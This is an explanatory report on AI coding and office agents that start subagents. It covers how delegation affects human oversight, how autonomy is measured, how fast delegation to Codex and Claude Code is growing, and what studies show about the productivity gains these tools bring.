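# AI agents that delegate to subagents: productivity effects and oversight

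## What are subagents, and what does it mean to give an agent more autonomy?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as files, a web browser or a command line. For example, an agent given a faulty program can read the code, change it, run it and try something else if it still fails, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Many agents can also start subagents, which are agents that do part of the task and report back. The agent that starts them, called the lead agent, divides the task and combines what they return. A multi-agent system is any arrangement in which several agents work on related tasks, with or without a lead agent. In March 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) described subagents as widely supported in coding agents.

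An agent's autonomy is how much it does and decides between human interventions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment rather than of a model. The same model has more autonomy when its user stops approving each action, or when the product's settings let it continue without asking.

Programmers adopted agents early and in large numbers, so most of the evidence about agents at work comes from software development. Most of it covers agents in general, while evidence about subagents comes mainly from controlled tests.

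### Some terms from software work

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes software production as a chain of stages. A repository holds a project's files and their history. A commit is a bundle of related changes that a developer records with a short description and that the team can later reverse. When a piece of work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, asking colleagues to inspect the commits and either request revisions or merge them into the project's main version. A release is a packaged version of the program with a version number and a list of changes.

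Commits and pull requests are intermediate units of work. Task-level productivity is the number of these units each worker produces in a given period, such as commits per developer per week. Final output is the finished product that reaches users, such as a release. A team could double its monthly commits and still put out only one release, for instance because the same two people have to review everything first. Since a release may have no users, Demirer and colleagues also looked at app marketplaces.

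### One job, done four ways

Suppose an online shop's website uses a payments library (a package of ready-made code), and a new version of the library renames several functions. Somebody has to find and update every call to the old functions, then test and release the updated site.

With autocomplete, the developer does nearly all of this. She plans the change, searches for the old calls and starts typing, and the tool suggests how the line might continue. She accepts, modifies or rejects each suggestion as she types (*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, 2026). She runs the tests and opens the pull request, and a colleague approves it.

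A synchronous agent is one that a person watches and steers while it works. The developer describes the update in a sentence or two. The agent then searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and revises its edits, while she watches, approves changes and interrupts if it goes wrong. The agent does most of the acting and some of the checking, and they share the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. As a rough measure, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). These figures are for coding agents in general, not subagents.

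An asynchronous agent takes a task, works unattended and returns a result for review. Here the developer describes the update in an issue, a task description on the code-sharing platform GitHub, and assigns it to the agent as she would to a colleague. GitHub's asynchronous agent, which appeared in May 2025, runs on a rented cloud machine, where it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and puts its commits in a draft pull request. The developer sets the goal, and the agent plans the steps, carries them out and checks the work first. She then reviews the pull request herself and approves the work by merging it.

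Demirer and colleagues point out that synchronous and asynchronous use have become harder to tell apart, because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. A developer who has been following the tool's work can switch to asynchronous use just by leaving it alone for twenty minutes. The terms therefore describe a way of working more than a kind of product, and a study that classifies developers by the tool they installed will misclassify some of them.

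A lead agent with three subagents would first decide how to divide the same issue. It might have one subagent list every call to the old functions, a second read the new library's documentation, and a third run the existing tests to find out which ones pass before anything changes. The lead agent would then compare the three reports and edit the code itself. The subagents only read material and run tests, which fits the advice in OpenAI's *Subagents* to begin with read-heavy work, since agents that edit the same code at once can create conflicts. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* gives a similar example, in which a lead agent investigates a rise in server errors and may run at most three subagents at a time, for deployments, errors and dependencies.

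The developer still sees and approves one pull request, but agents now plan how to divide the work and are the first to check the parts. In an interactive session, she may also have to approve actions by agents she is not looking at. OpenAI's setup guide for Codex, also titled *Subagents*, describes approval requests that appear from a subagent's thread while the user is reading the main one.

The AI does not decide to release the site in any of the four versions. In Demirer and colleagues' model, autocomplete helps only with writing code, synchronous agents also help with commits and pull requests, asynchronous agents produce commits and pull requests themselves, and only people handle the later stages, including release. This modelling choice fits the tools they studied, but it is technically possible for a team to let an agent publish releases too.

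### How a subagent works

Subagents are largely a response to a problem with the context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at once. An agent's window fills up with every file it opens and every error message it receives, and its answers can get worse as irrelevant material accumulates.

The lead agent begins by writing instructions for the subagent. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for building on Claude Code, these instructions are normally all that the lead agent passes down. The subagent also starts with its own standing instructions, a list of the tools it may use and, usually, a file of project-wide notes. It does not receive the earlier conversation or anything the lead agent has looked up. If the developer said an hour ago that nobody should touch the refunds page because another team is rewriting it, and the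 lead agent leaves that out of the instructions, the subagent will not know unless the project notes mention it.

The subagent then works in its own context window. It may open forty files and follow several false trails, but only its final message, a summary of that work, goes back to the lead agent. The lead agent may summarise that message again when it answers the person.

Subagents can save a lot of space in the main agent's context. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-service agent that needs one fact about an order. Looking up the order directly would add more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history to the agent's context (a token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, and the usual measure of usage and cost). A subagent can read the history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens the agent needs. Subagents can also run in parallel, so independent subtasks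 take only as long as the slowest one. A developer can give a subagent read-only tools so that it cannot alter anything. However, a system with subagents uses more tokens in total than a single agent would.

The same filter can hide information from the lead agent. In the payments example, suppose the first subagent skips a folder it cannot open and reports only that it found fourteen calls to the old functions. The lead agent has no particular reason to doubt that number, because it checks the report and not the search itself. Details also get lost between subagents. If one finds a security flaw that affects another's work, the lead agent has to notice the connection and pass the information on. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that after several such handoffs, critical details are often "lost or summarized away". The warning draws on Anthropic's experience with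 its own and its customers' systems rather than a measured rate, but the company sells the feature and so has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Subagents' hidden work can still be saved. Claude Code, for example, keeps each subagent's full transcript in a separate file. But someone has to open that file, and a tidy summary can discourage people from doing so.

Some arrangements let agents share more context. A fork is a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far, so it has the earlier instructions, but the agent that started it still gets back only a short report. Agents in a team can persist across many assignments and build up knowledge of their own part of the work. Other multi-agent systems have no lead agent, and their members read from and write to a common store. Every agent can see the others' findings immediately, but two of them may pursue the same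 line of inquiry.

### Working longer, running several, delegating

People use "more autonomous" to describe at least three changes: an agent works for longer, or on a larger goal, before it returns to the user; a person runs several agents at once; or an agent starts subagents on its own initiative. Each can happen without the others. For example, a developer might run a single agent that works for three hours, five agents in separate windows that each need attention every two minutes, or one agent that starts three subagents and returns within thirty seconds.

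*Agentic Autonomy Levels*, by the engineer Osmani (2026), separates two aspects of autonomy. One axis is how far a single agent goes, and the other is how many agents run and who coordinates them. The number of agents and who coordinates them are also worth separating, because a person who manages ten agents directly has a coordination load that a person with one lead agent and nine subagents does not. Osmani recognizes this difference and disparagingly uses the term "fleet cosplay" for running dozens of parallel agents while a human still coordinates every dependency by hand.

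The distinction is not always clear in data either. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex users by OpenAI and academic co-authors, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measure concurrency, the number of agents one person has running at the same time. They count turns in different threads that overlap for more than 30 seconds, and interpret high counts as people managing a team of agents. But Codex also gives each subagent a thread, so under the measure as worded, one request that starts several subagents might look like a person managing several agents.

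Whether an agent delegates without being asked depends largely on the product. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* observed that the prompt for Anthropic's research tool fixed the number of subagents, and predicted that models would learn to choose for themselves. Claude now decides when to start subagents and how many to use. Subagents can start their own subagents, and the default limits are twenty at once and three layers. In mid-2026, Codex started subagents only on explicit request. By September, OpenAI had extended this to cases where a project's instructions call for delegation, and ChatGPT could delegate on its own initiative at its highest setting, "Ultra". Claude Opus 5 delegates so readily that Claude Code's standard setup adds an instruction not to do so unless asked. A jump in the number of subagents may therefore reflect a changed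 default rather than a change in what users want.

### An agent that starts others overnight

The distinctions are harder to apply when nobody is watching the agents work. For example, a scheduled agent might read the shop's list of open issues at 2 a.m., pick five and start a subagent for each. One of those subagents might start two more. By the start of the workday, the shop would have four pull requests and a note about the issue the agents couldn't resolve.

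This work is clearly asynchronous, but not necessarily long, since perhaps no agent ran for more than ten minutes. Up to eight agents ran at once on one person's account, but she was asleep, so we can't use that number to judge her skill at managing agents. The change that happened was the third kind, because an agent chose the tasks and delegated them.

The scheduled agent counts as highly autonomous because it chose which issues to tackle and how to split them, and also ran without human intervention, possibly for weeks after she wrote the schedule. Time without intervention proves little by itself, because an ordinary nightly backup also runs for months without intervention and makes no decisions. If she had listed the five issues and written each subagent's instructions herself, the agent would have been much less autonomous, even with the same time since her last intervention.

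An agent working overnight relies on permissions the user granted in advance. In Codex, if no one can be prompted for approval during a run, any action that needs new approval fails, and the lead agent receives the error. The user's next chance to object to the actions that succeeded is the pull request.

If the scheduled agent only launched five independent jobs, and each sent its pull request straight to her, the jobs would be asynchronous agents started by software rather than subagents. None of them would report back to the agent that launched them. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* makes a similar distinction between subagents, which work within one session, and independent background sessions that a person monitors. This matters for checking the work, because only subagents' work reaches the person through a lead agent's summary.

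### Measures of autonomy

No instrument records autonomy directly, so researchers use stand-ins.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per turn | Time from when the agent starts work until it stops | Faster models and parallel subagents shorten turns without reducing autonomy |
| Tool calls | Actions such as opening a file or running a command | Many calls can be routine, and single calls do not reveal the plan behind them |
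| Human turns and interventions | Prompts, approvals and interruptions | A person may watch closely and never step in |
| Estimated human time for the task | How long a skilled person would need | How long the agent ran, and how much help it had |
| Concurrency | Agents running at once for one person | Who started them, who coordinates them and what each decides |
| Total runtime | Running time of all agents, added together | Whether one agent worked for ten hours or ten agents for one |

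Estimated human time causes the most confusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compared this estimate with its own logs, in which 99.9% of Claude Code turns ended within about 42 minutes. The two numbers are compatible because METR used human time to measure task difficulty, while Anthropic measured how long each turn ran. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports the share of users who have made at least one request whose estimated human time exceeds a threshold such as eight hours, so someone who did so once counts the same as someone who does it every day.

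Human interventions are also hard to interpret as a measure of autonomy. In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. This suggests that supervision falls with experience, but experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation that people stop checking every step and start watching for trouble seems plausible, though the company adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

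Delegating to subagents affects measures of autonomy differently. When the lead agent in the payments example hands work to three subagents, the turn probably gets shorter, but tool calls and total runtime across the agents probably increase because they duplicate some effort. The number of human prompts stays at one, and the estimated time a human would need stays the same because the job hasn't changed. A researcher who measured only turn length would conclude that autonomy had fallen.

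Usage figures may not include overnight runs. Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive runs, such as those from batch scripts, from their runtime totals. Anthropic also limited its study of 400,000 sessions to interactive use, and said that non-interactive use made up a substantial share of activity.

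## How much work do people delegate to agents, and how fast is delegation growing?

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the agents and earn more when customers delegate more. Outsiders can't check their usage logs, but their figures are still the best available, and some are unflattering to the companies.

The fullest account is the June 2026 study of Codex by Johnston and colleagues. All six authors list an affiliation with OpenAI, and two of the academics worked on the study as paid contractors. The study compares individuals on personal plans, people on the business plans of outside organisations, and OpenAI's own staff. Language models labelled users' messages by type of user, type of task and, for a small sample, how long the work would take a person. The researchers did not read the messages. Like the other usage data below, the study covers agents in general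 and does not single out subagents.

### Who uses Codex

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Growth was fastest among people who do not write software. OpenAI puts their increase since August 2025 at 137-fold for individuals and 189-fold for outside organisations. Both groups started very small, though, and over the same period OpenAI released desktop apps and opened Codex to free accounts. Software work remains the most common use in all three populations.

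In June 2026 the populations compared as follows. (A skill is a saved set of instructions that Codex can reuse.)

| | Individuals | Outside organisations | OpenAI staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People active on ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens across both products | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once during a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
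| Codex users who used a skill during a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first two rows differ so much because the few people who adopt Codex use it heavily, and because an agent writes far more text than a chatbot does. The same gap appears within a single occupation. Among engineers at outside organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens, but the average engineer got only 26.8% of their tokens from it. In a team of ten where nine engineers use only the chatbot and one runs agents all day, Codex might produce 90% of the team's tokens, yet the average engineer's share would be 10%. The first row is therefore the better measure of how many people delegate.

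Codex use is also only a rough measure of delegation. In the week before 11 June, about 60% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, so the rest may have been closer to ordinary conversation. Some delegation also happens in ChatGPT, where 22% of turns used a tool.

### How large the delegated tasks are

Johnston and colleagues measured task size by having a small language model estimate how much hands-on time each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. The share who made at least one request of eight hours or more rose about twelvefold, from 2.1% to 25.6%.

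These are shares of users, not of tasks, so they don't show that a quarter of requests are day-long jobs. Axios, in *AI agents are here for real this time*, reported the shares correctly but said the requests "save more than an hour of human work". The study estimates how long the work would take without AI. The time saved is smaller, since the user has to explain the job and check the result, and the agent may fail. The study measures what people asked Codex to do, not whether it succeeded.

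The share of users who send at least one long job can also rise without any change in the typical request. If one request in a hundred is a day-long job, a person who sends ten requests a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one such job, while someone who sends thirty has about a 26% chance. Some of the increase may therefore come from people using Codex more often. The models also became better at long tasks over those months, which probably explains some of the increase too, but the published shares don't show how much each contributed.

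The time estimates are rough, and OpenAI describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact". The estimates come from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The researchers tested the estimating model on 1,000 programming-contest problems, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. That is good enough to tell easy problems from hard ones. But programming contests usually last a few hours, so the test is little evidence of whether the model can recognise an eight-hour job.

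The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, which suggests that people hand over the main job and then ask for corrections.

### How many agents run at once, and for how long

In the week before 11 June, roughly a third of Codex users outside OpenAI ran two or more agents at once at some point, and most of them never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's staff, nearly 29% ran five or more at once.

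Daily runtime is similarly uneven. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, they ran for about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running around the clock and up nearly 88% since early April. Runtimes outside the company were much lower, and the median user ran agents only occasionally. Over the same period, the 99th percentile rose by about 25% in outside organisations and 50% among individuals. These totals include gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses, so some of the time is waiting.

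The spread of skills is perhaps better evidence that people are reorganising their work, because there is little point in saving a procedure, such as a method for preparing a monthly report, unless you expect to delegate it again. The share of Codex users who used a skill in a given week rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. These figures include the use of preinstalled skills, such as one for generating images, but most of the growth came from skills that people or organisations had written themselves and from plugins, which bundle skills with connections to other software.

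### Why OpenAI's staff are not typical

OpenAI's employees can use Codex without limit. They know the models well, share tips with one another and have managers who want them to use agents. Other companies have to pay for the tokens, decide which files an agent may open and train people who have never used one. The staff figures therefore show how people use agents when they face few obstacles, and Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that this is not representative of a typical organisation today.

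Codex use among OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters illustrates how much those conditions matter. In January 2026 they barely used it. By early April it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%. The change coincided with a company-wide push that included training sessions and regular feedback. At outside organisations, which also had access to Codex, the average user in a legal role produced only 1.9% of their tokens with it in June.

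More recent figures from OpenAI concern its own researchers, who are probably the least typical users. In September, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) described researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the cost for the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. Most employers would set a limit if they faced sums like these. Spending is also a poor measure of how much work people delegate, because a more expensive model or a failed attempt raises the bill without getting more work done.

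The gap in usage is also widening among OpenAI's enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks these firms each month by output tokens per active user. In January 2026, the top tenth produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user as firms in the middle of the ranking. By June, they produced 8.3 times as many. The top group always uses more because firms are ranked by tokens, so the growth of the gap is more informative than its existence. In a given week, 19% of active users at the top firms used skills, compared with 3% at typical firms.

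All these firms can use the same models, so the growing gap must come from something else, such as their budgets, the kind of work they do or how they organise it. OpenAI presents the heavy users as leaders and advises the others on catching up. It also offers customers a personalised benchmark, so the publication is also sales material. The company concedes that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, and the ranking does not show that the heaviest users get more for their money.

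### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The median and 99.9th percentile turn lengths can move separately because they depend on different people. Only ten of every 10,000 turns lie above the 99.9th percentile, so a small group of enthusiasts can double it by handing over bigger jobs. The median depends on thousands of quick fixes and questions. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code was gaining users rapidly, and new users tend to give the agent less freedom. Their short turns would have held the median down even if existing users were delegating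 more.

Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain the longer turns, because the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. The company suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent, gave it more ambitious work and benefited from product improvements. This seems plausible, although users switching gradually to each new model would also smooth out the jumps.

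The longest turns then became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, as the number of users doubled within about a month. Anthropic suggests that the newcomers changed the mix of work, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks. The published series ends in February, so a doubling every three months would be a poor basis for a forecast.

People can use agents heavily even when individual turns are short. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

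How much people delegate also depends on which product they use. In a later report for its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic rated how much each conversation left to the AI's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kind of task. To produce a blog post, for instance, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. A gap remained when the conversations used the same model. So delegation can grow because people move from a chatbot to an agent, even if the model stays the same.

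### How many of these agents are subagents?

None of these figures counts subagents separately. The Codex concurrency data may include some, but in June 2026 Codex started subagents only on request, so people had probably started most of the overlapping agents themselves. A repeat of the study today would be harder to interpret because OpenAI's products now delegate more readily.

When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic sees their individual requests but has no reliable way to link them into sessions, so it often can't tell whether a request came from a lead agent, a subagent or an unrelated program. It can't use turn length to measure delegation either, because subagents working in parallel make a turn shorter.

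The growth of subagent use is therefore inferred from concurrency, runtime and product features. The inference is reasonable because the heaviest users run more agents for longer, and the products now make delegation easy. But a feature shows only what an agent can do, and some default settings discourage delegation. These sources are not enough to estimate a growth rate.

### What agents can do, and what people ask them to do

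METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much agents could handle, which is separate from how much people delegate to them. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The estimates cover agents in general.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. The paper put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

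The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. Paying skilled people to spend days on test tasks is expensive, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more in the task set it introduced in January. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, of a size that is plausible given the differences between testers, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

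METR's tasks are also more self-contained and better specified than the work in most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An employee who has worked on the same code for years might finish much faster. Models did worse when METR tried tasks that rely more on judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

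Udinmwen reports that OpenAI found agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The task length at which they succeed half the time would therefore be no more than a few hours, far below METR's figure of 27 hours. Results also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

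The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison using a stricter standard of 80% success. He finds that METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam converted the models' scores on a general capability index into METR-style figures, and because real workloads may include requests that nobody could complete. Even so, the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and METR's own description of its tasks gives a reason to expect one.

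Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the idea that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its best evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff gave the agent more freedom and got better results, which suggests that they had been too cautious before. But Anthropic benefits if customers delegate more, and its staff know the product unusually well. Other users may have good reasons to keep the agent's turns short, for example if their project is messy and the agent fails half of its three-hour tasks.

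Demand for long tasks can also grow faster than agents' ability to complete them, because users can request a day's work whether or not the agent can do it. Between December and May, the share of Codex users who requested at least one eight-hour task grew about twelvefold. At METR's doubling time, horizons would grow about 2.6-fold in five months. These growth rates aren't directly comparable, since a small increase in the size of requests can push many more of them over a high threshold.

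## Do more autonomous tools raise productivity more?

People can hand over bigger jobs without getting more done, so the growth of delegation doesn't show that agents raise productivity. To measure that effect, researchers have to estimate what the same people would have produced without the tool. They have done this by matching adopters with similar non-adopters, comparing two products on the same request, and assigning tasks at random. These studies concern agents in general, not subagents.

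### Developers before and after they adopt a tool

Demirer and colleagues combined the public records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's internal data on Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. They measured how each developer's weekly commits changed after she first used a tool. People often try a new tool just as they start on a lot of work, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with the entire increase in commits. To avoid this, the researchers matched each adopter with someone who had never visibly adopted any of the tools, had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks, and had opened a pull request at the same time of year, one year earlier.

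The one-year gap between the groups avoids two problems. By 2025, many developers who showed no public sign of AI use were probably using it privately, so comparing adopters with them would have hidden part of the effect. Developers who really were avoiding AI may have been less active in general. However, the estimate could include the effect of anything else that changed between the two years. This is less of a worry because the two groups' commits moved in parallel before adoption.

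Each effect is the percentage change from a developer's own earlier average, minus the same figure for her match. If she goes from four commits a week to ten (a 150% rise) and her match goes from four to five (a 25% rise), the effect is 125%. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because the first weeks include a burst of experimenting.

Autocomplete raised weekly commits by 36%, and synchronous agents raised them by 109%. Asynchronous agents contributed commits equal to a further 34% of what the developer had produced before.

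### How the effects add up to 180%

The paper's headline figure of 180% is the sum of the three effects, 36 + 109 + 34, rounded up. It is the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools, not the effect of asynchronous agents alone. The effects are combined because developers usually keep their old tools when they adopt a new one.

Adding the last two numbers is reasonable because both are percentages of what the developer committed before using an agent, and they count different commits. Adding the 36% is rougher, because it comes from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022. Most people who took up agents in 2025 probably had autocomplete already. If so, the effects should multiply, and 1.36 × 2.43 is about 3.3, an increase of 230%. But the 2022 adopters were about three times as active as the later ones, at 18 commits a week against 6, so their 36% may not apply to the later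 group. The study didn't follow one group of developers through all three tools, so 180% is only a rough total.

### Why the asynchronous step is smaller

The estimated gain is smallest for the most autonomous tools, partly because of how the researchers divided the credit. Developers who adopted an asynchronous agent also began using synchronous agents about five times as much, so the researchers had to separate the two effects. They credited asynchronous agents only with commits in the agents' own pull requests, and synchronous agents with any increase in the developer's other commits. If a developer hands a bug to an asynchronous agent and spends the free afternoon on a new feature, her commits for the feature count towards the synchronous effect, although the asynchronous agent freed the time.

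Commits may also be the wrong measure for asynchronous agents, which are meant to produce whole pull requests. These agents increased pull requests by 72%, slightly more than the 65% for synchronous agents.

The asynchronous estimate has no control group either. An agent can't have opened pull requests for a developer who hasn't used it yet, so the count starts at zero and can only rise. The 34% therefore includes work that the developer would otherwise have done herself. If she does less as a result, the estimated synchronous effect is smaller. The total can still be right, but the split between the two kinds of agent partly depends on how the work is counted.

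The larger step, from autocomplete to synchronous agents, doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy either, because the autocomplete estimate comes from 2022 and the agent estimates come from 2025, when the underlying models were far better. Gains from Claude Code also grew after Anthropic released a stronger model, even though people may have supervised it in the same way.

The differences between products support this doubt. Among synchronous agents, the long-run effect was 199% for Claude Code, 94% for Codex and 43% for GitHub's agent. GitHub's agent did little better than autocomplete, although it can edit several files and run tests by itself. Among asynchronous agents, the effect was 42% for GitHub's and 31% for Codex.

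Some of the gap between products probably comes from their users. Demirer and colleagues counted people as Claude Code adopters if they had saved a file of instructions for the tool in a public project. People who write such a file have put some effort into setting the tool up. For GitHub's synchronous agent, the researchers used Microsoft's records of when each person first tried it, so that group includes more casual users. They say their method can't separate the effect of a better tool from that of a more capable group of adopters.

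### Less active developers gain more, in percentage terms

The effects also vary with how much people were committing before they adopted the tool.

| Activity before adoption | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least active quarter | 85% | 217% | 105% |
| Second quarter | 26% | 113% | 35% |
| Third quarter | 21% | 79% | 17% |
| Most active quarter | 21% | 62% | 7% |

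These percentages apply to very different baselines. In the synchronous sample, the least active quarter had averaged 0.4 commits a week, so a 217% rise is less than one extra commit a week. The most active quarter had averaged about 21, so a 62% rise would be about 13 extra commits.

The headline figures give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another goes from 20 to 24, their average gain is 110%, but their combined output rises by 29%. The 109% figure for synchronous agents therefore fairly describes the average adopter's experience, but it is a poor guide to how much more code a company would get from its busiest engineers.

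Demirer and colleagues also divided developers into tenths by activity and estimated the change in the raw number of commits within each tenth. Synchronous agents raised commits by 25% in the second most active tenth and by only 12% in the most active one. Both gains are close to what earlier studies found for autocomplete. An employer whose developers already commit code all day can probably expect gains closer to these than to 109%.

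### Are adopters just busier?

Matching can't rule out that people adopt a tool because they expect to be productive. To find out how much this matters, the researchers repeated the analysis for GitHub Pro and Docker, two products that don't use AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra features for collaboration and computing. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. The researchers identified Docker users, like Claude Code users, by a configuration file in a public project.

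Commits rose sharply at first with both GitHub Pro and Docker, but most of the increase faded within about five weeks. The long-run effect was 14% for GitHub Pro, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 23% for Docker. Docker may really make developers more productive. But even if its whole effect came from busy spells, subtracting it would leave an effect of about 86% for synchronous agents overall, though only about 20% for GitHub's synchronous agent alone.

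The GitHub Pro test covers fewer than 1,200 subscribers, so its margin of error is large. It reaches about 36%, as large as the autocomplete effect, so the test can't show that the gain is real. Earlier field experiments provide better evidence. They found that autocomplete raised developers' output by about 26%.

The sample also includes only people who leave traces in public projects. Microsoft's records for November 2025 show that the researchers' method would identify only 24% of the people using GitHub's asynchronous agent. The others used it only in private projects, where most companies keep their code. Among the people the method would identify, about 73% of use was in public projects.

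### Is a commit a good measure of work?

Commits are easy to count and almost every developer makes them, but they don't show whether the code was good or needed. GitHub also doesn't record working hours, so a developer who enjoys using agents and starts working at weekends will appear more productive.

Agents may simply split the same work into more commits. Demirer and colleagues found that average lines per commit did not fall after adoption, which is some evidence against this. But agents also tend to write longer code than people do, so a commit of the same length may accomplish less. The gains also shrink at each later stage towards a release, which would be hard to explain if developers were simply producing more of everything.

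Epoch AI tried a different measure on the public code of OpenAI's Codex. For each merged pull request, it asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer working alone without AI would need to reproduce the change. It found that in a small but growing share of cases, one person's output for a day would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours. Unlike a count of commits, this measure gives a large change more credit than a corrected typo. However, it relies on AI models' estimates of human time, and people who build a coding agent for a living are not typical users.

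### The same request to a chatbot and an agent

Evidence from outside programming is more limited. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) compares two products from the AI company Perplexity. Its corresponding authors are Jeremy Yang of Harvard Business School and Jerry Ma of Perplexity, which has a stake in the results. Perplexity Search answers a question with cited sources. Perplexity Computer is an agent that can browse, run code, create documents and delegate work to subagents.

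Some users sent both products nearly identical first messages. The researchers sampled 10,000 such pairs from February to May 2026, keeping only Computer sessions in which the agent did something beyond research, such as creating a file. This controls for the user and the initial request, unlike a comparison of all sessions on each product.

Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. The medians were 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. These figures measure how much work the machine did, not how much it helped. Users stayed involved, sending an average of 5.3 messages in a Computer session and 2.8 in a Search session. In 38% of its sessions, Computer paused at least once to ask the user for something, most often approval.

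The more striking claim is that Computer cut the time to complete a task from 269 minutes to 36. Nobody timed people doing these tasks. The 36 minutes consist of the 26 minutes of machine work plus an assumed 10 minutes for the user to write the request and review the result. The researchers calculated the 269 minutes from the agent's own actions, by assigning each one a number of minutes that a skilled person would supposedly need:

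| What Computer did | Assumed human time |
| --- | --- |
| Searched the web or read a page | 0 minutes, since Search can do this too |
| Ran a terminal command | 5 minutes |
| Edited a file | 10 minutes |
| Wrote a new file | 15 minutes |
| Wrote and ran a piece of code | 15 minutes |

An agent that writes three files, makes five edits and runs ten commands would therefore be replacing 145 minutes of human work. But this calculation counts wasted actions as human work replaced. If the agent runs the same failing command six times before correcting a typing error, the estimated human time goes up by half an hour. A person might have spotted the error immediately or done the job another way.

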